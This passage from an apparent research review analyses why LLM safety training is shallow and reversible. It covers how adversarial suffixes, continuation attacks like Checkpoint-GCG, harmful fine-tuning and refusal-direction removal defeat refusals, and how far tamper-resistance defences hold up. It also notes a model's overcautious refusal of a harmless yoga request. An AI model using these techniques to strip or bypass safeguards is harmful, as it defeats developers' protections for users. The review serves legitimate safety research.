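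None of this tests the fourth power. Testing it would require measuring the loss of safety at many points early in training and estimating γ, which Springer and colleagues say still takes too much compute for large models.

### Is the safety geometry sharp or flat?

Springer and colleagues describe safety as concentrated in sharply curved directions, but Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training makes the loss landscape flatter. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which they estimated for each block of weights from refusals of harmful requests. They compared three models: a baseline, a version trained on 10,000 examples of refusals, and that version after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions. The fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 0% to 59.6%.

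Safety training lowered this sharpness roughly 100-fold in most layers. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it near the output, by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the last layer. In a comparison using science questions, the same matrix became only 1.2 times as sharp. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn recognition into refusal.

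Springer and colleagues measure how large one model's top eigenvalues are compared with the rest, while Guo and colleagues compare the largest eigenvalue between models. If safety training changes the eigenvalues from 100, 50 and 50 to 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss becomes much flatter, but its curvature becomes more concentrated in the largest eigenvalue. Guo and colleagues also find that curvature is concentrated for safety. In their baseline model, the top eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science questions.

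How Guo and colleagues estimated the matrix may also explain some of the flattening. The true Fisher matrix averages over responses the model would give. They used a common substitute, the empirical Fisher matrix, which averages over fixed responses, in this case refusals. In the one-weight model, the empirical value is (1 − p)² instead of p(1 − p).

| Probability of refusal | True Fisher information | Empirical version, refusals only |
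|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the true value is unchanged while the empirical one falls by a factor of almost 10,000. Guo and colleagues took their refusals from the same collection that they had used for safety training, so the trained model would have assigned them a very high probability. Much of the measured flattening could simply mean that the model had learned these responses. Likewise, the renewed sharpness after fine-tuning could result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. But this wouldn't explain why the middle layers became flatter while the last ones became sharper, so there may still be a real change near the output.

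Springer and colleagues also used fixed responses. This matters less for their result because they compared eigenvalues within one model, and a change in overall scale would not affect that comparison.

Guo and colleagues support their account by copying activations from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. However, little happens after that layer except converting the state into token scores, so a result near 100% was almost certain wherever the damage had occurred.

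In another experiment, more relevant to Springer and colleagues' theory, they selected the 100 ordinary instructions whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training. Fine-tuning on these still gave an ASR of 54.6%, compared with 63.4% for a random selection. So a harmless initial direction gave little protection, as Springer and colleagues would predict, although the result doesn't show that curvature was responsible.

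We also can't tell from their data how quickly safety fails. In a model trained with DPO, the attack success rate was 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples and 67.9% after 5,000. Essentially all of the decline in safety had happened by the first measurement, so a fourth-power curve and a straight line would fit equally well.

### Adversarial suffixes inside a safety basin

Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that a wide basin should also give some protection against changes to the input. Replacing a token changes the numbers that enter the first layer, and a suitable change to that layer's weights could have the same effect. Their bound for fine-tuning then also applies to token replacements, with r as the combined distance between the old and new tokens in the model's internal representation. They present this as a heuristic and note that it helps only for the small fraction of token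 pairs that are close enough, such as some that differ only in a leading space. An adversarial suffix can use any tokens, so the bound offers almost no protection against one.

Peng and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts at different points inside the basin. A public collection contained only six prompts that had jailbroken Llama 2, and four of them worked in their test. Some small random changes to the weights sharply reduced these prompts' attack success rate (ASR). The suffixes that GCG and similar methods find therefore seem to depend on the exact weights, which fits Wang and colleagues' results on weakened models.

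Peng and colleagues suggest adding noise to the weights before each response as a simple defence. They point out that an attacker could respond by searching for a single suffix that works on the original model and several noisy copies. In terms of the margin bound, such a suffix would need a larger margin, so it should also keep working after larger steps along a continuation path.

Their plot used the same prompts at every point, so it shows only where old suffixes fail. A nearby model that resists them may still be vulnerable to others. Checking this would require a new search at each point. Wang and colleagues needed an hour per request to run 1,000 iterations. At that rate, a single curve with 80 requests at each of 20 points would take about 1,600 hours.

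## Reversing safety fine-tuning and finding what it changed

Researchers can also study what safety fine-tuning did to a model by undoing it. If a little further training brings back the old behaviour, the fine-tuning probably left most of the network as it was. Researchers can then look for the parts that changed by copying pieces of the model or switching them off.

### Old behaviour and old weights

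Reversal can mean restoring a model's old behaviour or recovering its old weights. An attacker can restore the behaviour by training the safety-tuned model until it stops refusing, which is also how functional homotopy makes its weakened models. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) studies how to recover the weights. The attacker has several models fine-tuned with LoRA from the same source model and tries to reconstruct the source's weights to within a given precision, without access to the source itself. One fine-tuned model isn't enough, because many different pairs of source weights W₀ and LoRA update BA add up to the same matrix W₀ + BA.

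Further training can restore a model's old behaviour without restoring its old weights. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and refuses more often as x + y increases. It starts at (0, 0), and safety training on examples that affect only x moves it to (3, 0). Later training that lowers both weights equally moves it to (1.5, −1.5). The sum is zero again, so the model refuses as often as it did at first, but its weights are about 2.1 away from where they started.

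Recovering the weights from before safety training would give a continuation attack the starting point for a straight line to the hardened model. Restoring only the earlier behaviour also gives the attack an easy model to start from, but the path from there to the hardened model may cross a different part of weight space than safety training did.

### The compression argument for elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pre-training. They call a model elastic if a simple operation, using far less data than the alignment did, brings it back to within a fixed distance of the original. They measure this distance by comparing the models' behaviour, not their weights.

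Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that gives a text probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so a text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as compressing the training data better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset. In the theory, the probability that the model learns for a response is an average over the datasets Dᵢ, weighted by their sizes:

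p = ( |D₁| · p₁ + |D₂| · p₂ + … ) / ( |D₁| + |D₂| + … )

Let D₁ be the pre-training data and D₂ the much smaller alignment data. Ji and colleagues prove that when a small third dataset joins them, the compression of D₂ changes faster than that of D₁, roughly by the factor |D₁|/|D₂|. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the stiffer one stretches less:

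|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔKL₂

ΔKLᵢ is the change in the divergence between the model's predictions and dataset Dᵢ. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's divergence from the alignment data grows 1,000 times as much as its divergence from the pre-training data.

The theorem assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. Under the theorem's averaging, alignment would have almost no effect. Suppose 10% of 1,000 pre-training examples contain refusals, as do all of 10 alignment examples. The average refusal rate is then only 11%. Aligned models refuse far more often than that, so the order of training must matter. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is a different assumption, about how probabilities are distributed within each dataset.

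### Resistance and rebound

The experiments are easier to accept than the theorem. Ji and colleagues first tested whether a pre-trained model tends to keep its original distribution, which they call resistance. They trained three Llama models separately on general instructions, questions about truthfulness and safe responses, and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. Returning to an earlier checkpoint's responses gave a lower training loss than moving to a later one's in all 27 comparisons. With the safety data, the differences ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0432, on losses between 0.20 and 0.29.

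A pull towards pre-training is only one possible explanation. The two directions used different target responses, and the earlier model's may have been easier to predict. Also, only the later model had previously been in the other's state, having passed through it during training.

Rebound is the claim that a more thoroughly aligned model returns faster to its pre-trained state. To test it, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe dialogue, then on smaller amounts of unsafe dialogue. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. In every case the decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to resistance as the model nears its pre-trained state.

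Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their desired behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. Versions of TinyLlama trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens showed the same pattern as pre-training increased. These results match the direction the theory predicts, but three sizes from one family and a 1.5-fold range of data are too little evidence to establish a law. Ji and colleagues leave open how much pre-training data is needed for elasticity and whether elasticity grows predictably with model size.

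### What later work confirms and disputes

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found supporting evidence in ordinary fine-tuning in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They trained two chat models, Qwen and Llama, on 3,000 harmless examples chosen in three ways: by largest gradient, at random, and by gradient close to the median. They measured how far each trained model's predictions were from those of the pre-trained model and the aligned model. Before this training, the attack success rate was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama.

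| Model | Examples used | KL from pre-trained model | KL from aligned model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

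The examples that damaged safety most also moved the models closest to their pre-trained state, as elasticity predicts. But the Llama models stayed much closer to the aligned model than to the pre-trained one, even when the attack success rate had risen almost fivefold. A model can evidently lose much of its safety long before it returns to its pre-trained state. The large gradients came mostly from tasks with very short answers, which are unlike a chat model's usual style, so some of the movement may reflect a change in answer format.

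Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights towards the pre-trained ones, looking only at the weights that alignment had changed most. In parts of the last layer, gradients from the high-gradient examples pointed slightly more in that direction, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. They found no effect in the middle layers. They call this result preliminary, and their method of choosing examples doesn't depend on it.

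Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without referring to the size of the pre-training data. They split the effect of a training step on safety into a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current predictions. If every token is treated as unrelated to every other, the rebound force is

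R = −P · N⁺ + (1 − P) · N⁻

P is the probability that the model's response will be safe. N⁺ measures how narrow its safe responses are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, given that the response will be safe. If the model has only one way to begin a refusal, N⁺ is 1, and if it has ten equally likely ways, N⁺ is 0.1. N⁻ is defined the same way for unsafe responses.

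For a model with P = 0.9 and N⁻ = 0.1, R is −0.89 with a single stock refusal, a strong pull away from safety, but only −0.08 with ten varied refusals. If the model is mostly unsafe, with P = 0.1 and ten varied openings of each kind, R is +0.08 and the pull is towards safety. This force exists only during training. If the training data consisted of the model's own responses, the driving force would cancel it exactly.

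To test the effect of narrow safety training, Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B four kinds of safety training, ranging from a fixed refusal template to responses in many styles. The models with narrower training became less safe than the others, and they also lost their safety faster than models that started at the same level, even when the later training consisted of ordinary instructions. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend varied alignment data.

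They disagree with Ji and colleagues about the effect of more alignment. In their experiments, models returned quickly to the baseline however long the safety training had lasted. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. If one model starts at 95% and another at 80%, and both fall to 50% in the same number of steps, the first loses 45 points and the second 30, so the more aligned model falls faster but doesn't reach 50% any sooner. Similarly, stretching an ideal spring further makes it snap back faster but not in less time. This would not explain why the more aligned models of Ji and colleagues also ended up lower.

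Models that Huang and colleagues had trained to misbehave also returned after only a few training steps on harmless data. Elasticity would predict this too, since these models started from the same kind of pre-trained model.

Another result is harder to reconcile with elasticity. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed this until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original value, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models became safe again, so the earlier training still had an effect even though their behaviour had returned to the baseline. The same happened with misbehaviour, which suggests that a model that developers have repaired may relapse more easily than one that never misbehaved. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data but not DPO, and the experiments test its predictions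 without measuring the forces it describes.

Removing a model's safety training therefore probably doesn't restore the model that existed before it. Functional homotopy can work without restoring that model, so its success doesn't prove that weakening the model reversed the path the developer's training took.

### Early tokens and a single direction

It would be easy to explain why continuation attacks succeed if safety fine-tuning were a small, smooth change. The change is small if little of the model has to differ, and smooth if a model with only part of the change behaves somewhere between the original and fine-tuned models. There is better evidence that the change is small than that it is smooth.

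Measurements by Qi and colleagues suggest that safety fine-tuning has a small effect on a model's output. Safety-tuned models differed from their base models mostly in the first few tokens, and a refusal at the start was enough to make an untuned Llama model mostly safe. The result was even clearer for untuned Gemma-7B, which gave harmful responses to 85.4% of requests, but to between 1.0% and 14.1% when its response had to begin with a refusal phrase. The safety-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with one of two refusal phrases in 96.1% of cases, and the safety-tuned Gemma used a single phrase in 96.7%.

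Reversing safety fine-tuning mostly changes the same tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few positions, and the predictions there changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. So few updates can't have rebuilt the model's knowledge, so the result fits the idea that a thin layer of refusals had covered abilities that were still intact. But the model's behaviour didn't change smoothly, even if the underlying probabilities did, because the success rate jumped 54 points between the second and fourth updates.

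The whole network takes part in predicting every token, so an effect limited to a few tokens can still involve many weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied activations in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed differences between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, each of which is a direction in activation space. In each model, they found one such direction that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it from the activations, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

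Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes suppress this direction as it passes from one token to another, so a suffix can have much the same internal effect as weaker safety training. If a partly hardened model produces a weaker refusal signal, a suffix has less to suppress, and the attacker can strengthen the suffix step by step as the signal grows. This would fit well with a smooth change from the base to the chat version, although they did not study models between the two.

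Refusal involves more than this one direction. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests, but only 22.6% when the prompt included Llama 2's default safety instructions. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. These models may have had another way to refuse when given safety instructions. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment*, later researchers found that refusal involves several directions, arranged in a cone. Even a single direction in the activations can depend on many weights, since every layer can add to it.

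### Transplanting weights

*Localizing Safety Alignment* looks for those weights by copying parts of a safety-tuned model into a matching model without that safety training. The experiments used two pairs of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The test prompts were harmful requests that the safety-tuned model refused and the other answered, so copying every part would make the other model refuse them all.

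Each layer of these networks has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In six comparisons with 30 prompts each, copying all the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying all the attention weights. The next table shows results from a larger test on one of the pairs, with 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that the safety-tuned model wrongly refused.

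| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

In Qwen models of this size, the MLPs contain about seven times as many weights as the attention parts. That is close to the ratio of 61 to 8, so the result doesn't mean that an individual MLP weight matters more. The location may also depend on how developers train the model. SecAlign changed only attention weights and still made models much harder to attack with prompt injections, though resisting an injection differs from refusing a request.

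Transplanting the MLPs and attention separately restores a total of 69 refusals, and transplanting the two halves of the network separately restores 68, but the complete safety-tuned model refuses all 100 prompts. About 30 refusals therefore depend on both parts of each split. Transplanting more weights can also reduce refusals. With the MLPs divided into seven blocks, the best six restored 64 refusals and all seven restored 61. On one set of 30 prompts, adding the last block reduced refusals from 24 to 19.

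This is the clearest evidence that the change isn't smooth along every path. Hardening a model block by block can make it less safe at one of the steps. The result is weaker evidence about weight interpolation, which applies the same fraction of every change at once and keeps the parts matched to each other. A continuation attack could fail along a chain of block transplants and still work along a straight line between the weights.

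The transplants also point to a different part of the network than other studies do. The block covering layers 8 to 11, counting from 0, was the most useful in all six searches. Bach and colleagues found a pull towards pre-training only in the last layer, and Guo and colleagues placed the damage from ordinary fine-tuning near the output. The middle layers might produce the signal that leads to a refusal, and the late ones might convert it into words. In that case, later training could break refusal in different layers from those where safety training built it, but two model pairs are too few to settle this.

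### Refusal circuits

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) searched for refusal circuits, which are small sets of MLP neurons that can produce refusals without the other MLP neurons. A program chose the neurons so that the circuit refused harmful requests and the network without it complied. The search found circuits containing less than 1% of the neurons in base models that had had no safety training.

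These base models already refused between 15.6% and 48.0% of harmful requests. The circuits alone refused every harmful request, and the models without their circuits refused none. On a separate test, switching off the circuit raised the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B from 48.4% to 91.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it much less. Base models thus seem to contain a weak form of refusal, which safety training would need only a small change to strengthen. The circuits' 100% refusal rate is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a network fragment that refused every request, harmful or not, would also achieve it.

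Yu and colleagues then gave Llama-3-8B safety training and searched for the circuit at successive checkpoints. Each search began from the previous circuit, a warm start like the one in a continuation attack. They compared circuits by their Jaccard overlap J, the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. For circuits of equal size, the share of neurons in common is

2J / (1 + J)

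The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 1.00 to 0.78, so by the end successive circuits still shared about 88% of their neurons. The overlap between the base model and later checkpoints was about 0.60, which means their circuits shared about 75% of their neurons. The circuit therefore seems to have changed gradually and kept much of its original structure.

When Yu and colleagues ran independent searches on a single checkpoint, the circuits had an overlap of only 0.26, meaning they shared about 41% of their neurons. That is far more than the roughly 0.7% that two random sets of this size would share, but it means that one model contains several different circuits for refusal. The high overlap between checkpoints therefore comes partly from the warm start, which keeps the search close to the previous answer. The decline in overlap might also come partly from the search, if its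 results would have drifted even on unchanged weights. Repeating the warm-started search several times on one checkpoint would show how much they drift.

Yu and colleagues also limited safety training to the circuit. Llama-3-8B's ASR fell from 50.3% to an average of 5.5% over four runs, and its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced ASR only to 20.3%. Even so, training under 1% of the neurons, almost anywhere in the MLPs, can achieve much of the reduction. There may be many such small changes, so two developers who harden the same model could end up with refusals that depend on different neurons.

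### Attempts to make reversal costly

If refusal is a small addition to abilities that remain in the network, removing it should take little fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, have tried to prevent this removal with tamper-resistant training. One method, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. Other methods disrupt the internal activity that precedes a harmful answer, or perturb the model's activations during training.

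Developers have often reported that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, cite a review which found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. They then compared 21 open models, five of them with a published defence, under nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering, they searched for the version of the attack that did the most damage while lowering the score on a test of general knowledge by no more than 10%. They scored the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT.

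All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers that weren't in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore come from the model being less capable, and so less useful to an attacker.

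Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences left the average score under malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack, where one of them, Booster, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after tuning. Against the full attack, no version of the two defences they tuned brought the score below 0.82. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

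The same experiments are relevant to elasticity, although they measured how far safety fell, not how fast. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts, or slightly easier. Earlier safety training had no consistent effect. Post-trained Qwen3 models resisted tampering a little better than the base models. At 4 billion parameters, the post-trained model had an average score of 0.76 and the base model 0.84. The order was reversed for Llama 3, apparently because the tuned models wrote better answers once they complied.

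Developers can also filter texts about dangerous biology out of the pre-training data, so that a model never learns the answers, instead of teaching it to refuse the questions. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the pre-training data as an expensive remedy for elasticity. If further training pulls a model back to what it learned first, the model is safer when that didn't include anything dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier work had tested. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences based on refusal, so their results neither confirm nor contradict this.

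The contrast between tamper-resistant training and data filtering fits the idea that safety fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. Tamper-resistant training mostly tries to protect the refusals of a model that is still able to do what it refuses, so an attacker only needs to get past the refusals. A filtered model lacks those abilities, so the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Filtering is less useful against prompt injections, because developers want the model to follow instructions.

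Even a strong defence may add little to the price of an attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most developers of leading open-weight models don't report how well their models resist tampering. The only exception the paper's authors know of is OpenAI, which published the results of adversarial fine-tuning carried out on gpt-oss before its release.

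## What the success of these attacks does and does not show

A successful continuation attack finds a suffix that defeats the hardened model, which proves that the model still has a weakness. Success alone does not show why a direct search missed the weakness, how fine-tuning changed the set of working suffixes, or whether the model's safety is superficial.

### The hardened model still has successful inputs

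This follows directly, because anyone can run the suffix on the final weights and check the response.

The proof applies only to the prompts on which the attack succeeded, and finding one working suffix is almost no evidence of how many others exist. Safety training can shrink the success set enormously without emptying it. Llama-3's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² suffixes of 20 tokens, so if only one in every 10⁹⁰ still worked after training, about a trillion working suffixes would remain.

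Some networks are surjective, meaning that they can produce any output if given the right input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) analyses which building blocks of modern networks have this property. Whether a block has it can depend on the weights. For example, an attention layer whose value matrix is zero always outputs zero. But this analysis treats inputs as continuous, while a suffix must consist of actual tokens, and the finite set of possible suffixes may miss an output that some continuous input would produce. A continuation attack gives more useful evidence because it finds actual tokens.

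### Direct search fails because of its starting point

The last stage of Checkpoint-GCG is an ordinary GCG search on the hardened model, and it differs from a direct attack mainly in its starting string. A successful attack therefore shows that GCG can break the hardened model when it starts from a better string.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with other ways of improving GCG on 50 prompts, again using Llama-3 hardened with SecAlign. They tried three other starting strings and three changes to the algorithm.

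| Version of GCG | Steps allowed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Usual row of punctuation marks | 500 | 6% |
| Random strings, with restarts | 500 | 6% |
| Target word, repeated | 500 | 6% |
| Suffix that had worked on another prompt | 500 | 16% |
| Memory of earlier suffixes | As many as Checkpoint-GCG | 2% |
| Different loss function | As many as Checkpoint-GCG | 10% |
| Several tokens replaced at once | As many as Checkpoint-GCG | 16% |
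| Suffix carried through the checkpoints | Checkpoint-GCG itself | 88% |

Changing the algorithm helped very little. Plain GCG succeeded on 12% of prompts with the same number of steps, and the best of the three changes succeeded on only two more.

The result for the borrowed suffix is harder to interpret. Starting from that suffix raised the number of successes from three to eight, which could be chance, and the optimization ran for only 500 steps. A suffix tuned to one prompt may also be a poor starting point for another, even on the same model.

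A test on a second model gives stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues used the universal suffix that Checkpoint-GCG had found on the SecAlign version of Llama-3 to attack Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B with a later version of the defence. Unchanged, the suffix worked on 63.9% of 198 new prompts. After five more GCG steps, using ten training prompts, it worked on 78.3%. When they started from an ordinary GCG suffix instead, 5,000 steps on the same model produced one that worked on none of the new prompts, so the starting point mattered far more than the number of steps.

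The step counts also fit this explanation. Almost half of Checkpoint-GCG's successes took fewer than 1,000 steps in total across all checkpoints, while direct searches often ran for thousands of steps on a prompt and still failed.

However, a bad start is an obstacle only for a particular search method. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) and *Claudini* (2026) report that adaptive attacks without checkpoints have also broken defences of this kind. The evidence therefore supports only the limited claim that GCG fails from its usual starting points on prompts where it can succeed from better ones. A stronger search may not need the better start.

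### Safety training shrinks the success set but keeps it inside the old one

On this view, safety training only ever removes suffixes from the success set. With θ₀ as the weakened model and θ₁ as the hardened one, the claim is

S(θ₁) ⊆ S(θ₀)

If the claim were true, every suffix that works on the hardened model would also work on the weakened one, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Wang and colleagues looked for counterexamples in what they present as a preliminary study of transfer. They took 50 requests on which an attack had defeated the original model and tried the same suffixes on its weakened versions. Most still worked on Vicuna, but many failed on Llama-2 and Llama-3, even though the weakened models were supposed to be easier to attack. They suggest that the overlap between two models' success sets depends on how far apart the models are and how thorough the original alignment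 training was.

These results count against the claim, but the test is limited because Wang and colleagues made the weakened models by further training instead of using the models from before safety training. Safety training could have shrunk the success set without moving it, and the later weakening could then have moved it.

Some failures may also come from how the researchers measured success. If a weakened model had learned to produce the agreeing phrase and little else, the judge would count the attack as a failure even if the suffix's attack loss was low enough to put it in the success set.

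A study of unrelated models at first seems to favour the claim. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) used GCG to produce 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on each of four chat models. Suffixes from a small Llama 3.2 model, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on a Qwen model than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

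But suffixes can transfer more often from Llama to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama even if neither model's set of successful suffixes contains the other's. Suppose 100 suffixes work on Llama, 1,000 work on Qwen, and 50 work on both. Then half of Llama's suffixes work on Qwen, while only 5% of Qwen's work on Llama. If Llama's set lay inside Qwen's, all 100 of its suffixes would work on Qwen. The asymmetry may only mean that more suffixes work on Qwen than on Llama.

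The evidence that safety training shrinks the set of working suffixes is also indirect, because none of these experiments measures the set's size. GCG finds a working suffix less often after safety training, but this would also happen if the set stayed the same size and moved further from the strings where the search usually starts.

A better test would be to take the final suffixes from Yang and colleagues that defeat SecAlign and compute their attack loss on the undefended model and on every checkpoint between it and the defended model. The comparison would need to include each prompt without a suffix, because an undefended model may follow the injected instruction anyway. If the loss on the undefended model were often higher with the suffix than without it, fine-tuning must have changed what these strings do.

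In any case, a continuation attack doesn't need nested success sets, only a search that can get from one working suffix to the next.

### Solutions move smoothly with the weights

Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for why the search can do this. Their first-order formula predicts that a fine-tuning step usually makes the attacker's target less likely for a given suffix. If the best suffix varies continuously with the weights, as they assume, the old suffix would start the next search close to the new best one, inside its basin of attraction.

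The formula applies to one fixed suffix at a time, so we can't use it to determine whether the best suffixes for different models are similar. A small change in the probabilities can make a completely different suffix the best one.

The formula also doesn't explain why a direct search gets stuck. If fine-tuning lowered the target's log probability by the same amount for every suffix, GCG would make the same choices as before, because it only compares suffixes with each other. It would just need more steps to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning can obstruct the search only by lowering the log probability more for some suffixes than for others, which changes the shape of the input landscape.

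The assumption of continuity is a bigger problem. Suffixes are discrete, so a suffix that varied continuously along an unbroken path through weight space could never change. The best suffix for the undefended model would then also be the best for the hardened one, and the attack wouldn't need to adjust it.

It makes more sense to assume only that a few token replacements are enough to turn a good suffix for one model into a good suffix for the next. Each GCG step replaces at most one token, so the number of steps limits how much a suffix can change. When Yang and colleagues used all 898 checkpoints, GCG took fewer than five steps per checkpoint on average, so most of the suffix's 20 tokens usually stayed the same from one model to the next.

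This average understates the work done in the difficult period between training steps 10 and 50, where the attack through 102 checkpoints spent most of its roughly 3,100 GCG steps per prompt. That interval contains at most 41 checkpoints, so each took more than 35 GCG steps on average. That is enough to replace every token in the suffix, though GCG may have changed some positions repeatedly and left others alone. Counting the tokens that differ between consecutive suffixes would show how much of the suffix changed, and the attack already produces the suffixes needed for this.

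Yang and colleagues also looked for smooth movement inside the model. When a language model processes a token, each of its attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. Earlier research had found that prompt injections draw some heads away from the user's instruction and towards the injected text. Yang and colleagues identified these heads in the hardened model and measured the attention that they paid from the last token of the prompt:

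attention to a passage = sum of the weights on its tokens, averaged over the selected heads

They calculated this on the final model for both the user's prompt and the attack (the injected instruction and its suffix), using the suffix from every checkpoint. Suffixes from the earliest checkpoints had only a mild effect. Across training steps 10 to 50, attention shifted rapidly from the user's prompt to the attack, and it changed little after that.

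The steady change in attention is good evidence that the intermediate problems lead towards a solution to the final one, since GCG optimised these suffixes for other models and didn't use the final model until the last stage. It fits the functional homotopy results, where the loss of the intermediate suffixes on the original model also fell fairly steadily. But the suffix itself may not have changed gradually, because a completely different string could produce the same effect slightly more strongly.

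Part of the result was also predictable. The averages cover only successful attacks, and the researchers chose these heads because injections affect them. If the heads matter, their attention had to end up on the attack, so only how it shifted there is informative.

The shift in attention is not specific to continuation either. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 suffixes that ordinary GCG had found on Gemma 2 without any chain of models. They measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last token before the response. The suffixes contributed at least one and a half times as much as other kinds of text in the same position, including handwritten jailbreaks, and in some layers they accounted for nearly all of that output. Suffixes that worked on more requests had a stronger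 effect.

They also tested whether this flow of information causes the jailbreak. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the few formatting tokens just before the response, successful attacks consistently failed. When they copied the attention output at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

Continuation therefore seems to lead GCG to a kind of solution that it also finds unaided on easier models. To test whether the smooth shift in attention depends on continuation, one could track attention during the few direct searches that succeed against SecAlign. If attention shifts just as steadily in those, the smooth shift is a general feature of successful GCG searches and offers little support for the idea that solutions change gradually as the weights change.

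### Safety training is superficial

The success of a continuation attack does not by itself show that safety training only adds a thin layer of refusals on top of unchanged behaviour. That conclusion needs two further premises. There is separate evidence for something like this, such as the concentration of safety training's effects in the first few tokens of a response.

Inferring from a successful attack that safety training was shallow requires two premises. The first is that the suffix bypasses the safety training and restores the model's earlier behaviour. The suffix could instead exploit another part of the network, or a weakness that the safety training itself created. The second premise is that continuation attacks would usually fail against a model whose safety training had changed it more deeply. If they succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, a success wouldn't be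 evidence for either kind.

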